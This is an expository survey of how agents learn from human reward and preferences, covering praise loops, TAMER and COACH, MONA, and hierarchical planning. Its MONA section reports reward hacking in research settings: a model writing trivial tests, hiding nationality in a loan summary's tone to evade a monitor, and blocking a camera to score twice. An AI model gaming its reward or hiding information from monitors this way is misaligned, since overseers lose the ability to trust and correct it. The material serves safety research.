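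The second experiment removed that weakness by having 42 people, recruited online, train agents in real time. They were asked to teach a simulated robot to find water "as fast as possible" on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. Each person got an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and trained it until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

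The higher the discount factor, the less often the agents succeeded. Agents with a discount factor of 0 succeeded significantly more often than those at 1 (p = 0.0006) or 0.9 (p = 0.03), but about as often as those at 0.7. Of the 42 models of the trainers' signals, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Half of the trainers who criticised more than they praised had still created one.

Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working. One, who was training an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key had much effect. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more criticism than praise, but this wasn't enough to make these far-sighted agents perform well.

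Strong discounting helped because the reward from a loop comes only later. A myopic agent compares the praise for going forward with the criticism for going back, and goes forward. But it learns only which action the teacher liked in each square. It doesn't learn that the water is a goal or that a shorter route is better, so the teacher has to supervise every move and do all the planning needed to make the route fast.

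### Letting the task continue

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone removed the penalty for finishing. When the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start and kept collecting points. With the same change, a robot on the block task that finishes and begins again would earn 4 points every four steps, or 1 per step. That is more than it would earn by repeatedly raising and lowering its arm, which gives 0.5 points every two steps, or 0.25 per step.

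In the fuller account of this experiment, Knox and Stone report on 107 trainers, with 20 to 23 at each discount factor. Agents did about equally well at every factor below 1, and a high share of praise was no longer a sign of failure. At factors up to 0.9, trainers who gave more praise relative to criticism tended to have more successful agents. The far-sighted agents had also learned more about how to reach the goal than the myopic ones. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the goal five times and started them from each of ten squares that were not on the best route. Of the 19 trained at 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the best route, 9 of those 19 found another way within 100 steps. Only one of 14 agents found another way at 0.9 and one of 12 at 1, and none did at lower factors.

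An agent that finds a new route has learned something about the goal that a list of approved moves would not have taught it. But restarting the task doesn't by itself teach speed. If the teacher gives +1 for every sensible step, a seven-step plan and a four-step plan both earn 1 per step. The faster plan earns more per step only if the teacher withholds the +1 for wasted steps or gives an extra reward on arrival, which a faster agent collects more often.

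The approach also depended on thorough planning. VI-TAMER updated all 30 squares about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large environment. Knox and Stone therefore tried a variant that planned only along routes starting from the agent's current square. Its agents first reached the goal after an average of 272 steps, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. The researchers suspect that praise again caused the problem. Squares the agent had visited had mostly earned points, while unvisited ones still had a value of zero, so the agent stayed near where it started.

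The last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal. VI-TAMER again did best when the task continued. When runs ended at the goal or the pit, the weaker planner did better than VI-TAMER, perhaps because it was worse at finding the loops. Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for practical use and far-sighted learning for research.

### Praise as communication

The trainers on the grid might have created circuits only because people like to be encouraging. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), tests whether people instead use rewards to tell a learner which actions are correct, without expecting the learner to collect them.

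In the first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. They saw each of the 24 possible moves on a nine-square grid separately and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the responses along a loop that led most of the way to the house and back to the start through the garden. For 36 of the 39 people, the total was positive, with an average of +1.20.

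Ho, Cushman and colleagues report in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that 35 of these 39 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four words of praise to getting nothing. These people understood that a dog might want the rewards, but they still gave rewards that made the loop worthwhile.

Most teachers fell into two groups of 17. One group rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while the other rewarded any move along the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house. The second approach teaches speed poorly under any of the three readings, because a dog that wanders up and down the path gets as much praise per move as one that heads straight for the door. Only one person gave rewards that would suit a learner trying to collect as much reward as possible.

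A second experiment tested whether people withdraw the extra praise once the dog has learned. In it, 37 people trained one dog that was programmed to improve over several days. When the dog walked the loop on the eighth day, 24 of them still gave it a positive total. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog first behaved perfectly for seven days, and the average total for the loop fell to +0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. People still praised the correct steps, but less than before.

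In the 2019 article, the result held whether the scale offered only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, or only spoken ones. Ho and colleagues also had people train learners that actually responded to feedback, including some that collected rewards and exploited loops, and found the same strong tendency to use rewards as communication. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval.

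### Approval that depends on the learner

If people's signals are comments, they may depend on what the learner was doing before, contrary to TAMER's assumption. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether they do by having people train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain squares. In the first two runs, some dogs crossed the forbidden squares, some took a safe but slow route, and some took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the safe but slow route.

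On a scale from −50 to +50, feedback on the first step of that third run averaged +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had taken the slow route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best one. Average feedback on the same step was positive only when the step improved on the dog's earlier behavior.

This only partly supports COACH's interpretation of feedback as an advantage signal. If the signals were exact advantages, a dog that repeated its slow route would get about zero and a dog that had got worse would get the most criticism. People were, if anything, harsher on the dog that repeated its route, although the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Still, the criticism of the slow route shows that teachers can express a preference for speed in feedback on a single step when they can see the entire course on one small grid.

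A TAMER agent can abandon a good action when praise for it fades. Suppose the teacher sends the advantages in the earlier table. At first the robot estimates +5.4 for using the hand and +2.4 for using the tongs. As it adopts the hand, the praise drops to +0.6, and TAMER's estimate for the hand falls too. Once the estimate is below 2.4, the robot switches to the tongs and becomes 3 seconds slower, although the teacher never stopped approving of the hand. Under COACH, by contrast, even faint praise makes an action more likely.

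MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of forgetting in a real robot. They used many quick rewards to teach a TAMER agent to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still. But after they rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forward, because that single reward was weaker than the earlier ones and lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still.

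COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tested on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three and failed on the two that combined simpler behaviours. One of the researchers did all the training and deliberately gave the style of feedback COACH is built for, so the comparison doesn't show how well either would learn from ordinary users.

Newer studies offer less direct evidence on these questions. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated stretches of behaviour instead of single steps. They often gave different ratings to stretches that earned similar scores from the environment, so a designer can't assume that people's approval matches those scores.

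Another approach is to tell the judge exactly how to label a step. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) scores each step of a software agent's work by its contribution to the task. If five correct steps complete the task, each is worth 1/5, and a wrong step with four still to go is worth −1/4. The scores of a plan's correct steps always add up to 1, so an agent that sums them has no reason to prefer a short plan to a long one. An agent that treats each score as a verdict does have a reason, because the first step earns 0.2 in a five-step plan and 0.1 in a ten-step plan. But the rule ignores how long each step takes, so it scores the hand and magnet methods equally because both take four steps.

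### Keeping approval local on purpose

So far, short-sighted learning has been a way of coping with how people give praise. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead recommend it to guard against reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would object to if they understood it. An agent that looks far ahead may find a plan that does this, and the plan is hard to catch when it takes several steps that each look harmless.

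Suppose the robot's reward depends on total time, and a sensor in its hand stops the clock. A far-sighted robot might learn to knock the sensor out of place on the way to the table so that the clock stops early. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) removes the incentive for the early step. The overseer, a person or program that judges the agent, predicts how useful each action will be later, and the agent maximises only its immediate reward plus that prediction:

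$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The formula has the same form as TAMER's, and only the teacher looks ahead. Knocking the sensor earns no immediate reward, so the robot learns to do it only if the overseer approves. The robot still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, and MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step.

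Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods received the same rewards for the same steps, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. It scored higher in training than the model trained with MONA but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

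In the second, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for another. The MONA model did not, and it scored about as well as a model can without that information.

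The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The far-sighted agent learned to block it and the MONA agent didn't. The reward also included a penalty of 0.01 per step to encourage speed. A fully myopic agent receives the same penalty whichever action it takes, so the penalty can't affect its choice, and any pressure to finish quickly has to come through the overseer's approval.

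### What local approval costs

A MONA agent learns only the plans that its overseer can recognise as good. If the overseer wrongly believes that the magnet is faster, the robot keeps using the magnet. An agent that learned from measured times would discover that the hand saves 6 seconds. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later judged it brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move.

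Approval doesn't have to be perfect, though. When researchers added random errors to the overseer's predictions in Camera Dropbox, the myopic agent did the task less reliably. Letting it look a few steps ahead restored good performance without hacking, even when the errors were large, but looking further ahead brought the hacking back.

The overseer could instead base approval on measured outcomes, by letting someone finish the job after each action and recording how long it took, much as AggreVaTe does with its expert. This gives an accurate cost-to-go, but it once again lets the agent gain approval by influencing the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this on the loan task, where a frozen copy of a model made the decision and each summary was scored by the outcome. The agent soon learned to slip nationality into the summary in a way that influenced the frozen model.

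For a preference about speed, the choice therefore depends on how much the designer trusts the clock. If the agent can't interfere with it, measured times are better than an overseer's guesses. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA is most valuable when measurements of the outcome are imperfect. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but have in mind later systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

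A practical version would probably need a trained model to give the approval, since people can't judge millions of steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a first attempt at this. In the original project's released data, the ordinarily trained agent hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of runs and did the intended task in 7.7 percent, while the MONA agent with perfect approval never hacked and did the task in 99.9 percent. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two trained classifiers, one predicting whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward.

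The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of runs. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The low success rate is also hard to interpret, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps and the original experiments used about a million. Heath attributes the failures to too little optimisation, but longer training might teach the agent either to do the task or to exploit the classifiers.

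## Grouping steps into a hierarchy

A robot that chooses between "fetch the block by hand" and "fetch the block with the magnet" makes one decision and can compare the total times, 12 and 18 seconds, directly. Grouping steps therefore makes a whole-plan criterion easier to apply, as long as how the robot finishes one group has little effect on the next. When the quickest way to finish a group leaves the robot badly placed for what follows, the problem of the misleading first step recurs at the level of groups.

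### Tasks and methods

Planning researchers often describe groups of steps as a hierarchical task network (HTN). In an HTN, a task is an activity such as fetching a block. The agent can carry out a primitive task with a single operator, but it has to break a compound task into subtasks. Each method for doing this lists the subtasks and the preconditions for using the method.

| Task | Method | Preconditions | Subtasks |
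|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the block | By hand | The hand is empty | Drive to the table, move the arm over the block, lower the arm, close the hand |
| Fetch the block | With the magnet | The block is metal and the magnet is within reach | Pick up the magnet, carry it to the block, lower it, switch it on |

An HTN planner works through a list of tasks. If the next task is compound, the planner picks a method whose preconditions hold and puts the method's subtasks in the task's place. If the task is primitive, the planner adds it to the plan and updates its description of the situation. If it can't continue, it goes back and tries another method. The plan is complete when the list is empty.

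A method's subtasks may be compound too. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) gives the example of a rescue drone. To search the disaster area Alpha, the drone scans the location Zulu, checks it for survivors, and then searches the rest of Alpha. Checking Zulu breaks down into rescuing Maria and checking Zulu again, which leads to rescuing John and one more check. Each rescue breaks down into four primitive tasks: fly to Zulu, pick up the survivor, fly to the safe haven, and drop off the survivor.

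A robot that ranks its operators at every step may need four preferences to get through a four-step method, while a robot that picks a whole method needs one. The difference grows with the length of the job. The earlier 20-step job had about a million possible plans. If its steps form five groups of four, and the robot has two methods for each group, only 32 plans remain. The robot can no longer find the others, so whoever writes the methods has to make sure that the 32 include a good plan.

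The robot can also store each method's total time and energy, so it can choose again when the teacher's trade-off between time and energy changes. Grouping commands into subtasks, as Instructo-Soar did, is not enough for the robot to compare methods without those totals. Adding the times of several methods gives the total time only if the robot carries them out one after another, not in parallel like the baking and the icing.

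### Actions that last many steps

In reinforcement learning, a group of steps can be represented as an option. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as having three parts: the situations in which the agent may start it, a policy for acting while it lasts, and a rule for when it ends. For example, an agent might start a door-opening option wherever there is a door, follow a policy for reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and end the option once the door is open. Because an option contains a policy instead of a fixed list of steps, the agent can react to what happens along the way. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step.

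To plan with options, the agent needs to know where each one ends and what it costs in total. Write $c(s,o)$ for the total cost of running option $o$ from situation $s$, and $s'$ for the situation in which it ends. If the agent may use only the options in a set $O$, its best cost-to-go is

$$C^*_O(s) = \min_{o \in O} \left[\, c(s,o) + C^*_O(s') \,\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation with options in place of single steps. The agent can learn both quantities by running each option many times and averaging the results.

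Sutton and colleagues show how much options speed up planning on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room has two options, one for walking to each of its hallways. When the agent plans with single moves, correct values spread from the goal by one square per round of calculation, and after two rounds most squares still have none. With the hallway options, values spread room by room, and after two rounds the agent knows the best policy everywhere. The example favours options because the goal is itself a hallway. The agent would also need single moves to reach a goal in the middle of a room.

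Even when the options do reach the goal, they may take a roundabout route. In another example, an agent crosses an open space using controllers that each head straight for one of seven landmarks. The fastest route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps, but the fastest possible route takes 425. Sutton and colleagues improve the first route by letting the agent drop an option partway whenever it expects switching to another to take fewer steps. They prove that this never makes the result worse. The agent cuts the corners and arrives in 474 steps, saving 126 of the 175 wasted steps with almost no extra planning.

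### Learning which methods give short plans

In the options examples, a designer supplied the groups. In *Learning Methods to Generate Good Plans* (Hogg, Kuter and Muñoz-Avila, 2010), a program learns both the methods and their values from complete plans. A person provides the example plans and describes each task, including what must be true once the agent has accomplished it, but doesn't comment on individual steps.

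The first program, Q-MAKER, goes through every stretch of each example plan, starting with the shortest. When a stretch accomplishes one of the described tasks, Q-MAKER creates a method that records how. It can then use that task as a subtask when it analyses longer stretches, so it builds the hierarchy from the bottom up.

Q-MAKER also gives each method a value. Whenever the agent uses a method, it receives a reward of −1 for each primitive subtask that the method contains. The rewards for all the methods in a finished plan therefore add up to minus the plan's length. If $R$ is the total reward from using method $m$ for task $t$, including everything that happens inside its subtasks, and the program has already observed the method $k$ times, the update is

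$$Q(t,m) \leftarrow Q(t,m) + \frac{1}{k+1}\left[\, R - Q(t,m) \,\right]$$

This keeps a running average. If a method leads to 4 steps, then 6, then 8, its value goes from −4 to −5 to −6.

The example plans may use a method in unrepresentative ways, so a program called Q-REINFORCE refines each method's value. It solves new problems by choosing at random among the applicable methods, and updates the value of every method it used after each decomposition is complete. The planner, Q-SHOP, then picks the applicable method with the highest value, whereas SHOP, the older planner it builds on, takes the first applicable method it finds.

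Hogg and colleagues tested the system in two standard planning domains: Blocks World, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, and Satellite, where it schedules observations. In each, they used 600 problems to learn the methods and another 600 to refine the values. They compared the system with other planners, including FastForward and SGPlan6, which look quickly for a good enough plan. The table shows how much longer each planner's solutions in Blocks World were than the shortest possible plan.

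| Planner | Average excess length |
|---|---|
| Q-SHOP with refined values | Almost none (shortest plan in 417 of 420 problems) |
| Q-SHOP with initial values | 13.3% |
| SHOP with the learned methods but no values | 13.6% |
| FastForward | 16.1% |
| SGPlan6 | 73.7% |

The values from the example plans alone made almost no difference. Nearly all of the improvement came from trying other combinations of methods and measuring the complete plans. Q-SHOP also solved each problem in under a second. HSP\*F, a planner that guarantees the shortest plan, failed to solve even moderately large problems within 30 minutes.

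In Satellite, Q-SHOP's plans were on average 7.6 percent longer than necessary, about as good as FastForward's, and refining the values didn't help. Q-SHOP has to carry out tasks in the order it receives them. Blocks World has a natural order, but in Satellite the given order often ruled out the shortest plan, whichever methods Q-SHOP chose.

These experiments counted steps. On the block task, Q-SHOP would rate the hand and the magnet equally, because both methods take four steps. Replacing each −1 with minus the step's duration would in principle make it rate the hand higher, but Hogg and colleagues leave actions with unequal costs to future work.

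Averaging can also hide differences between situations. Suppose the hand takes 12 seconds on dry blocks and 30 on wet ones, while the magnet always takes 18. If half the blocks are wet, the hand averages 21 seconds, so the robot always uses the magnet and wastes 6 seconds on every dry block. A separate method with the precondition "the block is dry" would solve this, but someone or something has to notice that the distinction matters.

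The random choices in Q-REINFORCE also distort the averages. If a subtask takes 2 steps one way and 20 another, its parent method's average counts it as 11 steps, even though Q-SHOP would always choose the short way. The near-perfect results in Blocks World suggest this did little harm there.

### When the best subtask spoils the plan

A hierarchy saves the most work when the agent can learn each subtask once and reuse it wherever it is needed. Dietterich (2000) designed a method around this idea in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. For each subtask, a programmer specifies when it ends, which actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and how desirable each possible ending is. The agent then learns which of those actions and smaller subtasks to choose in each situation.

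The main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi has to get a passenger and deliver them, and both subtasks use a smaller one, driving to a given place. Each action earns −1 and delivery earns an extra 20. MAXQ splits the value of doing subtask $a$ as part of task $i$ into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + K(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the reward collected during $a$, and $K(i,s,a)$ is the reward collected between the end of $a$ and the end of $i$. Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger and the trip then takes seven moves. With the pickup and the drop-off, the job takes ten actions, so it is worth 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ stores this as −1 for the next move, 0 for the rest of the drive to the passenger, −1 for the pickup, and 12 for everything after that.

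Each part stops at the end of its own task, so driving to a given square has the same value whether or not the taxi has a passenger, and the agent can ignore the passenger while it drives. With all such simplifications, MAXQ needs 632 stored values for the taxi task, compared with 3,000 for a learner without a hierarchy.

But a subtask solved without considering what comes after it can end in the wrong state. Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors and then reach a goal elsewhere in the building.

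| Door | Steps to leave the room | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The subtask "leave the room" ends at either door, so its best policy is to use the nearer door, A. The robot then takes the best route from door A to the goal and arrives after 13 steps. Each subtask is as short as it can be, but the whole plan is 4 steps longer than necessary. Using door B would add 2 steps to the first subtask and save 6 in the second, much like the first step of the hand method.

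Dietterich calls the 13-step policy recursively optimal, which means each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. The 9-step policy is hierarchically optimal, which means no other policy that fits the hierarchy does better overall. Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best policy without a hierarchy, as in the 600-step route between landmarks.

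A badly defined ending for a subtask can be worse than a detour, because the robot may never reach the goal. In Dietterich's two-room version of the example, a programmer might define the second room's subtask as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever.

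### Charging a subtask for what follows it

The most direct fix is to add the later cost to each ending. If the programmer adds 10 for leaving by door A and 4 for leaving by door B, the subtask's totals are 13 and 9, so the robot uses door B. The added numbers are the cost-to-go at each door, so the programmer has to supply only two numbers, rather than a number for every square in the room.

Rough guesses may be enough. From the robot's starting square, the charge for door A only has to be more than 2 higher than door B's. From other squares, the guesses have to be more accurate. For example, a robot 1 step from door A and 8 from door B should use door A, for a total of 11 steps instead of 12, but it will use door B if the programmer overstates the difference between the doors by 2 steps.

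The agent can also work out the charges itself. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts by guessing the charges, solves the whole hierarchy, replaces the guesses with the charges it has just calculated, and repeats. It always reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the problem several times, which may take as long as solving it without a hierarchy.

Charges that are right for one goal may be wrong for another. If the goal moves next to door A, a robot with the old charges will still walk to door B. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes hierarchical learners that choose the exit with the shortest total travel time for the current destination. A MAXQ designer can get the same result by making the destination part of the subtask, so that "leave the room" becomes "leave the room on the way to the kitchen".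 The robot then has to learn a separate version for each destination, so it can reuse less of what it learns.

Another fix is to split the subtask in two, "leave by door A" and "leave by door B". Each has only one ending, so the robot can't choose the wrong door within a subtask. It chooses the door at the level that plans the whole trip, where it can compare 3 + 10 with 5 + 4. This works well with two doors but less well when a subtask could end in hundreds of places.

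Letting the agent reconsider during a subtask helps with a different problem. Dietterich tested a taxi whose passenger changes destination 30 percent of the time, just after the trip begins. An agent using MAXQ with its simplifications reached the best hierarchical policy after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as a learner without a hierarchy needed to do as well. But that policy responds slowly to the change, and the learner without a hierarchy eventually overtook it. When Dietterich let the MAXQ agent choose again from the top of the hierarchy at every step, it reached the best possible performance too. Reconsidering would not help the robot in the room, however, if its only subtask for leaving heads for door A.

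A shared budget raises the question of which level of the hierarchy should receive each penalty. Suppose the taxi also has a fuel tank, uses one unit per move, and receives −20 if it runs out. The fuel level should affect whether the taxi goes to the filling station first, but not how it drives to a given place. If the driving subtask ignores the fuel level, though, the −20 seems to come at random after ordinary moves, and the agent can't learn to predict it. Dietterich calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem, where credit assignment means working out which choices were responsible for a result. His solution is for the programmer to assign the −20 to the top level, which decides when to refuel, and leave the penalty for each move with the driving subtask.

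### Teaching a task in pieces

People can group the steps themselves by dividing a demonstration into parts. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), 16 people taught a robot arm to restock a supermarket shelf by guiding the arm by hand. The arm has to grasp a carton by the top to lift it out of a box, but the carton won't fit on the shelf when held that way, so the arm has to put it down on a table and grasp it again from the side.

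Each person taught the task in two ways. In one, they demonstrated the whole task in a single movement and could correct the robot while it repeated the movement. In the other, they marked where one part ended and the next began. They could then let the robot carry out the parts it had already learned before taking over themselves.

Ten people got better results when teaching in parts, five when teaching the whole task in a single demonstration, and one did equally well with both. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time, and average scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.98). Eight people preferred teaching in parts, six preferred the single demonstration, and two liked both. Those who preferred parts liked being able to keep what already worked and redo only the rest.

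Teaching in parts did not make the robot faster. Successful runs averaged 46.3 seconds after teaching in parts and 46.1 seconds after a single demonstration. Participants had little reason to aim for speed, because the score counted how many attempts they needed before the robot succeeded. One participant said, "I do not need to consider the optimization of the whole task", which suggests that dividing the task may draw attention away from overall speed or cost. That makes teaching easier, but someone who thinks about one part at a time may also choose the nearest door even if it makes the whole route longer.

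### Hierarchies for language-model agents

Language models can write methods that people would otherwise have to supply. ChatHTN, the system that Xu and Muñoz-Avila extend, is an HTN planner that prompts ChatGPT for a sequence of primitive tasks when none of its methods apply. After adding the sequence to the plan, the planner checks that the task's intended effects hold, for example that Maria is at the safe haven.

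In the extended version, the planner turns each successful answer into a reusable method. It replaces names with variables, so that a method for rescuing Maria from Zulu can also be used to rescue John from somewhere else. It then works backwards through the steps to find what must be true at the start for all of them to succeed, and stores these conditions as the method's preconditions.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested this on package delivery and on search and rescue. They removed one handwritten method at a time and had the planner attempt ten random problems. When the planner learned methods, it called ChatGPT less often and solved at least as many problems as without learning, sometimes more, because each extra call risked a wrong answer. With or without learning, it did badly when the top-level method was missing, since ChatGPT then had to write the entire plan. They used GPT-4 Turbo, which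 is far behind current models, so those failures are weak evidence of what a language model could do now.

The planner lacks a cost estimate because of how it is designed, and a better model would not change that. It stores the first method that works and doesn't call ChatGPT again while that method applies, even if the method is slow. Similarly, a robot that asks for help only when it is stuck never learns that there is a faster way. Hogg and colleagues' values could in principle address this by recording what each learned method costs and prompting the planner to try others.

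Language models can also learn to set their own subgoals during training. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls ArCHer (2024) the pioneering work on hierarchical credit assignment for language-model agents that act over many turns. ArCHer learns to estimate how much each turn contributed to the result, then uses those estimates to train the model's choice of words within the turn. But it groups steps by turn, and one subgoal may take many turns.

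*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups the turns by subgoal. On every turn, the model outputs a decision to keep or change its subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, for example, its first subgoal might be to find the cup. Training treats everything the model does under one subgoal as a single large step, and judges the choice of subgoal by the total reward from that step plus the reward the model can expect afterwards.

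Training also judges each action within a subgoal. It compares the agent's expectations before and after the action:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V^{\text{next}} - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the turn, and $V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o)$ is the total reward the agent expects from situation $s_t$ onwards while pursuing subgoal $o$. Before the subgoal's last turn, $V^{\text{next}}$ is the same estimate for the next situation. On the last turn, it is the total reward the agent expects from the situation where it chooses its next subgoal. If the robot in the room had a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, its last step through door A would count as −1 − 10 = −11 and its last step through door B as −1 − 4 = −5. The agent thus learns in training the penalties that Dietterich's programmer had to guess.

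Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER completed 97.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3 percent of WebShop tasks. The best competing method, GiGPO, which also scores individual steps but has no explicit subgoals, completed 90.8 and 75.2 percent. The gap was especially large on tasks with several dependent parts. When the agent had to find two objects and put both in the same place, HiPER succeeded 95.5 percent of the time and GiGPO 79.2 percent.

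Some of the improvement came from having the model state its subgoals. With a smaller model, giving GiGPO HiPER's output format raised its success rate on ALFWorld from 86.7 to 91.1 percent, while HiPER reached 95.3 percent. So about half of the 8.6-point gain came from the format and the rest from the way HiPER assigns credit. Without training, however, the format lowered the model's success rate from 8.3 to 2.9 percent.

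Peng and colleagues measured success rather than time or cost. The same equations would handle a penalty for every turn, and the agent could then learn which subgoals lead to shorter runs. Without such a penalty, a successful run of 30 turns gets the same reward as one of 10, except for discounting.

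## Learning the whole-plan preference itself

A penalty for every turn gives an agent a reason to finish sooner, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. The right size depends on how much the teacher would give up to save a turn. Few teachers could put a number on that, but most could say which of two finished plans they prefer. The agent can estimate the number from enough of these choices and then work out the steps itself.

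Drabble, Gil and Tate (1994) observed that human planners already judge plans this way. When a client asks for one plan, planners can tell a better solution from an ordinary one and propose it. When a client asks for several, planners can offer plans that differ in kind, relaxing a different criterion in each to explore the trade-offs.

### Keeping skills apart from preferences

In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, Shapiro and Gervasio start from what Shapiro and Langley called the separation hypothesis, the idea that a designer should write down what an agent may do separately from what it should prefer among those options. The options then stay fixed, and teaching only has to change the preferences.

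Shapiro and Langley tested this on a simulated three-lane freeway with several hundred cars, one of which could learn. They gave that car a single driving skill, which made it brake in an emergency and let it change lanes, slow down or carry on when it came up behind a slower car. Where the skill left a choice, the car learned from its reward which option to take. They trained four drivers that differed only in that reward.

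The "airport driver" lost reward when it strayed from its target speed. The "safe driver" lost reward when a collision was only a short time away. The "goldfish driver", which carried an imaginary fishbowl, lost reward for every change of speed or lane, and the "reckless driver" gained reward from near misses. The four drove very differently. The safe driver left the longest gap to the car ahead and strayed furthest from its target speed, although its reward took no account of speed. The goldfish driver left the shortest gap, because a car that avoids changing speed creeps up on the one in front. The reckless driver couldn't just crash, because emergency braking was part of the skill and the driver couldn't override it.

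The researchers chose those rewards by hand. A related program, INCA, learned a user's preferences while helping to schedule the response to chemical spills and similar incidents. It showed the user several candidate schedules, and the user picked one to develop further. INCA scored schedules with a weighted sum of their attributes and adjusted the weights after each choice.

Shapiro and Gervasio planned to combine the two systems in a car whose passenger could call out "Slow down!" The car would raise its estimate for slowing down and lower its estimate for cruising. That would be convenient for the passenger, but it would bring back the original problem, because the passenger would again be judging one action at a time.

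### Estimating the trade-off from two choices

Suppose the robot that fetches the block has a third plan, sprinting, in which it drives to the table at top speed and then uses its hand. It has the totals for all three plans.

| Plan | Time | Energy | Teacher's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 12 s | 7 units | $12 + 7w$ |
| Magnet | 18 s | 4 units | $18 + 4w$ |
| Sprint | 10 s | 9 units | $10 + 9w$ |

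The robot doesn't know $w$, the teacher's weight on energy. The teacher first chooses the hand over the magnet, so $w$ must be below the crossover at 2. Then the teacher chooses the hand over the sprint, so $12 + 7w < 10 + 9w$, which means $w > 1$. After two choices, the robot knows that $w$ lies between 1 and 2.

The robot can now predict a choice the teacher has never made. Suppose it must carry the block to a shelf, either up a ramp (20 seconds, 10 units) or along a level route (23 seconds, 6 units). The level route takes 3 more seconds but saves 4 units, so it is better whenever $w > 0.75$. The robot can take the level route without asking the teacher.

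If the level route took 26 seconds, it would be better only when $w > 1.5$, and the robot couldn't tell whether that was true. Asking which route is better would then be useful, because either answer halves the interval. Labels on the first step of fetching a block would not have helped with either route. Once the robot has a value for $w$, it can use time plus $w$ times energy as the cost of each step and find the best steps with the Bellman equation.

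People are not perfectly consistent, so most methods treat a choice as evidence about $w$ instead of proof. A common assumption is that the chance of choosing one plan over another depends on the difference between their total costs:

$$P(\text{hand preferred to magnet}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,(C_{\text{magnet}} - C_{\text{hand}})}}$$

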